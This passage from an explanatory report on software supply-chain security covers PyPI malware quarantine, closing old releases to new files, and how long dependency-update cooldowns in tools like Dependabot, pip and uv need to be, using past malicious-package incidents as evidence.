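Staging is still optional, but GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) says that in January 2027 npm aims to stop long-lived automation tokens from publishing directly, so projects that use them will have to switch to staging or trusted publishing.

### Malware reports and quarantine

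Once a malicious release is public, PyPI relies mainly on people to report it. Users can report it from the package's page, and security researchers who scan new uploads have a faster channel. PyPI can then quarantine the project, which stops installers from finding it while staff investigate.

PyPI gives extra weight to reports from researchers with a good record, and when the reports carry enough weight, it imposes a quarantine without waiting for staff. PyPI credits this system with stopping the malicious telnyx release in March 2026. The quarantine was not especially quick, coming 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report. The system still has to wait for enough reports before it can act.

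PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. It closed 66% within four hours and 92% within a day, with one full-time safety employee and a few volunteers. About 160 reports took longer than a day, and these times are counted only from when somebody reports the package.

Quarantine needs an honest registry. If attackers controlled PyPI, they could ignore the reports or quarantine a security fix.

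### Closing old releases to new files

As a precaution, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases older than 14 days. It knew of no attack that had added a malicious file to an old release, and believed this was because attackers did not know they could.

The length of the limit was a compromise. A database query in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found that, since the start of 2025, 1,295 projects had added a file to a release at least 14 days after publishing it, and 2,008 had done so after at least three days. A three-day limit would therefore have disrupted about 55% more projects than a 14-day one.

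PyPI warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because installers have no way to check whether a release is closed. A planned upload standard, PEP 694, should define one.

### How long a cooldown needs to be

Cooldowns began as a way to avoid broken builds. Renovate, a tool that updates dependencies automatically, added one in 2019 because npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) attributes the later wave of adoption to security. Between September 2025 and April 2026, pip, npm and several other installers gained or improved the feature. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot, its own update tool.

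Three days is much longer than the best-known recent attacks lasted. The malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases were online for less than four hours and ultralytics 8.3.41 for about 12 hours, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked all three.

A cooldown would have done less against quieter attacks. The false torchtriton package was available for about five days and the malicious ctx release for about ten. bernat.tech reports roughly 2,000 downloads of ctx a day. If every user had waited three days, about 14,000 of the 20,000 downloads could still have happened. With the seven-day delay that bernat.tech suggests for company mirrors, the figure would have been about 6,000. No practical cooldown would have stopped the package that stole Amazon credentials for more than three years.

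Cooldowns also delay security fixes. If a project publishes a fix on Monday, a user with a three-day cooldown gets it on Thursday, and in the meantime attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Dependabot and Renovate avoid most of this delay by exempting security updates. They identify these updates from published advisories, so a fix released without an advisory is still delayed.

pip cannot tell a security fix from any other release. The user has to notice the advisory and set the cooldown to zero for that installation. pip's setting covers the whole command, so brand-new releases of other packages can come in with the fix, whereas the installer uv allows an exception for a single package. The user should also rely on an independent advisory, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in the notes of a malicious release.

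A three-day cooldown with exceptions for known flaws seems worth the delay for most teams. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* quotes GitHub explaining that the default takes users "past the window where most of these attacks live".

### If everyone waits

Cooldowns seem to depend on other people installing the release first. If everybody waited three days, nobody would run the malware during that time, and the first victims might appear on the fourth day.

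The March attack on LiteLLM partly supports this objection. A user discovered the attack because the malware crashed a computer, and under a universal cooldown that crash would have happened three days later.

Much malicious code can be detected before it harms anyone, however. Researchers and automated scanners download new releases to read the code or run it in isolation, and neither needs to wait. Maintainers also have time to notice a release they did not make. Willison observes that the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and of axios, a popular JavaScript package, appeared on the registries without a matching release on GitHub. A program could check for this mismatch within minutes.

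A cooldown would also make independent rebuilding more useful, because three days is enough time for a rebuild and a human review, at least for packages that the tools can rebuild without many false alarms.

In practice, not everyone will wait before installing new releases. Willison cites a count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM in March, 88% of which allowed the malicious releases to be installed. People who install such packages without a cooldown will continue to provide early warnings, though few have agreed to take that risk for everyone else.

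Nobody has measured how many attacks scanners alone would catch within three days. If more users adopt cooldowns, attackers will have more reason to write malware that evades scanners and stays inactive for a week, and registries will need to pay for more of the detection work that affected users now do unpaid.
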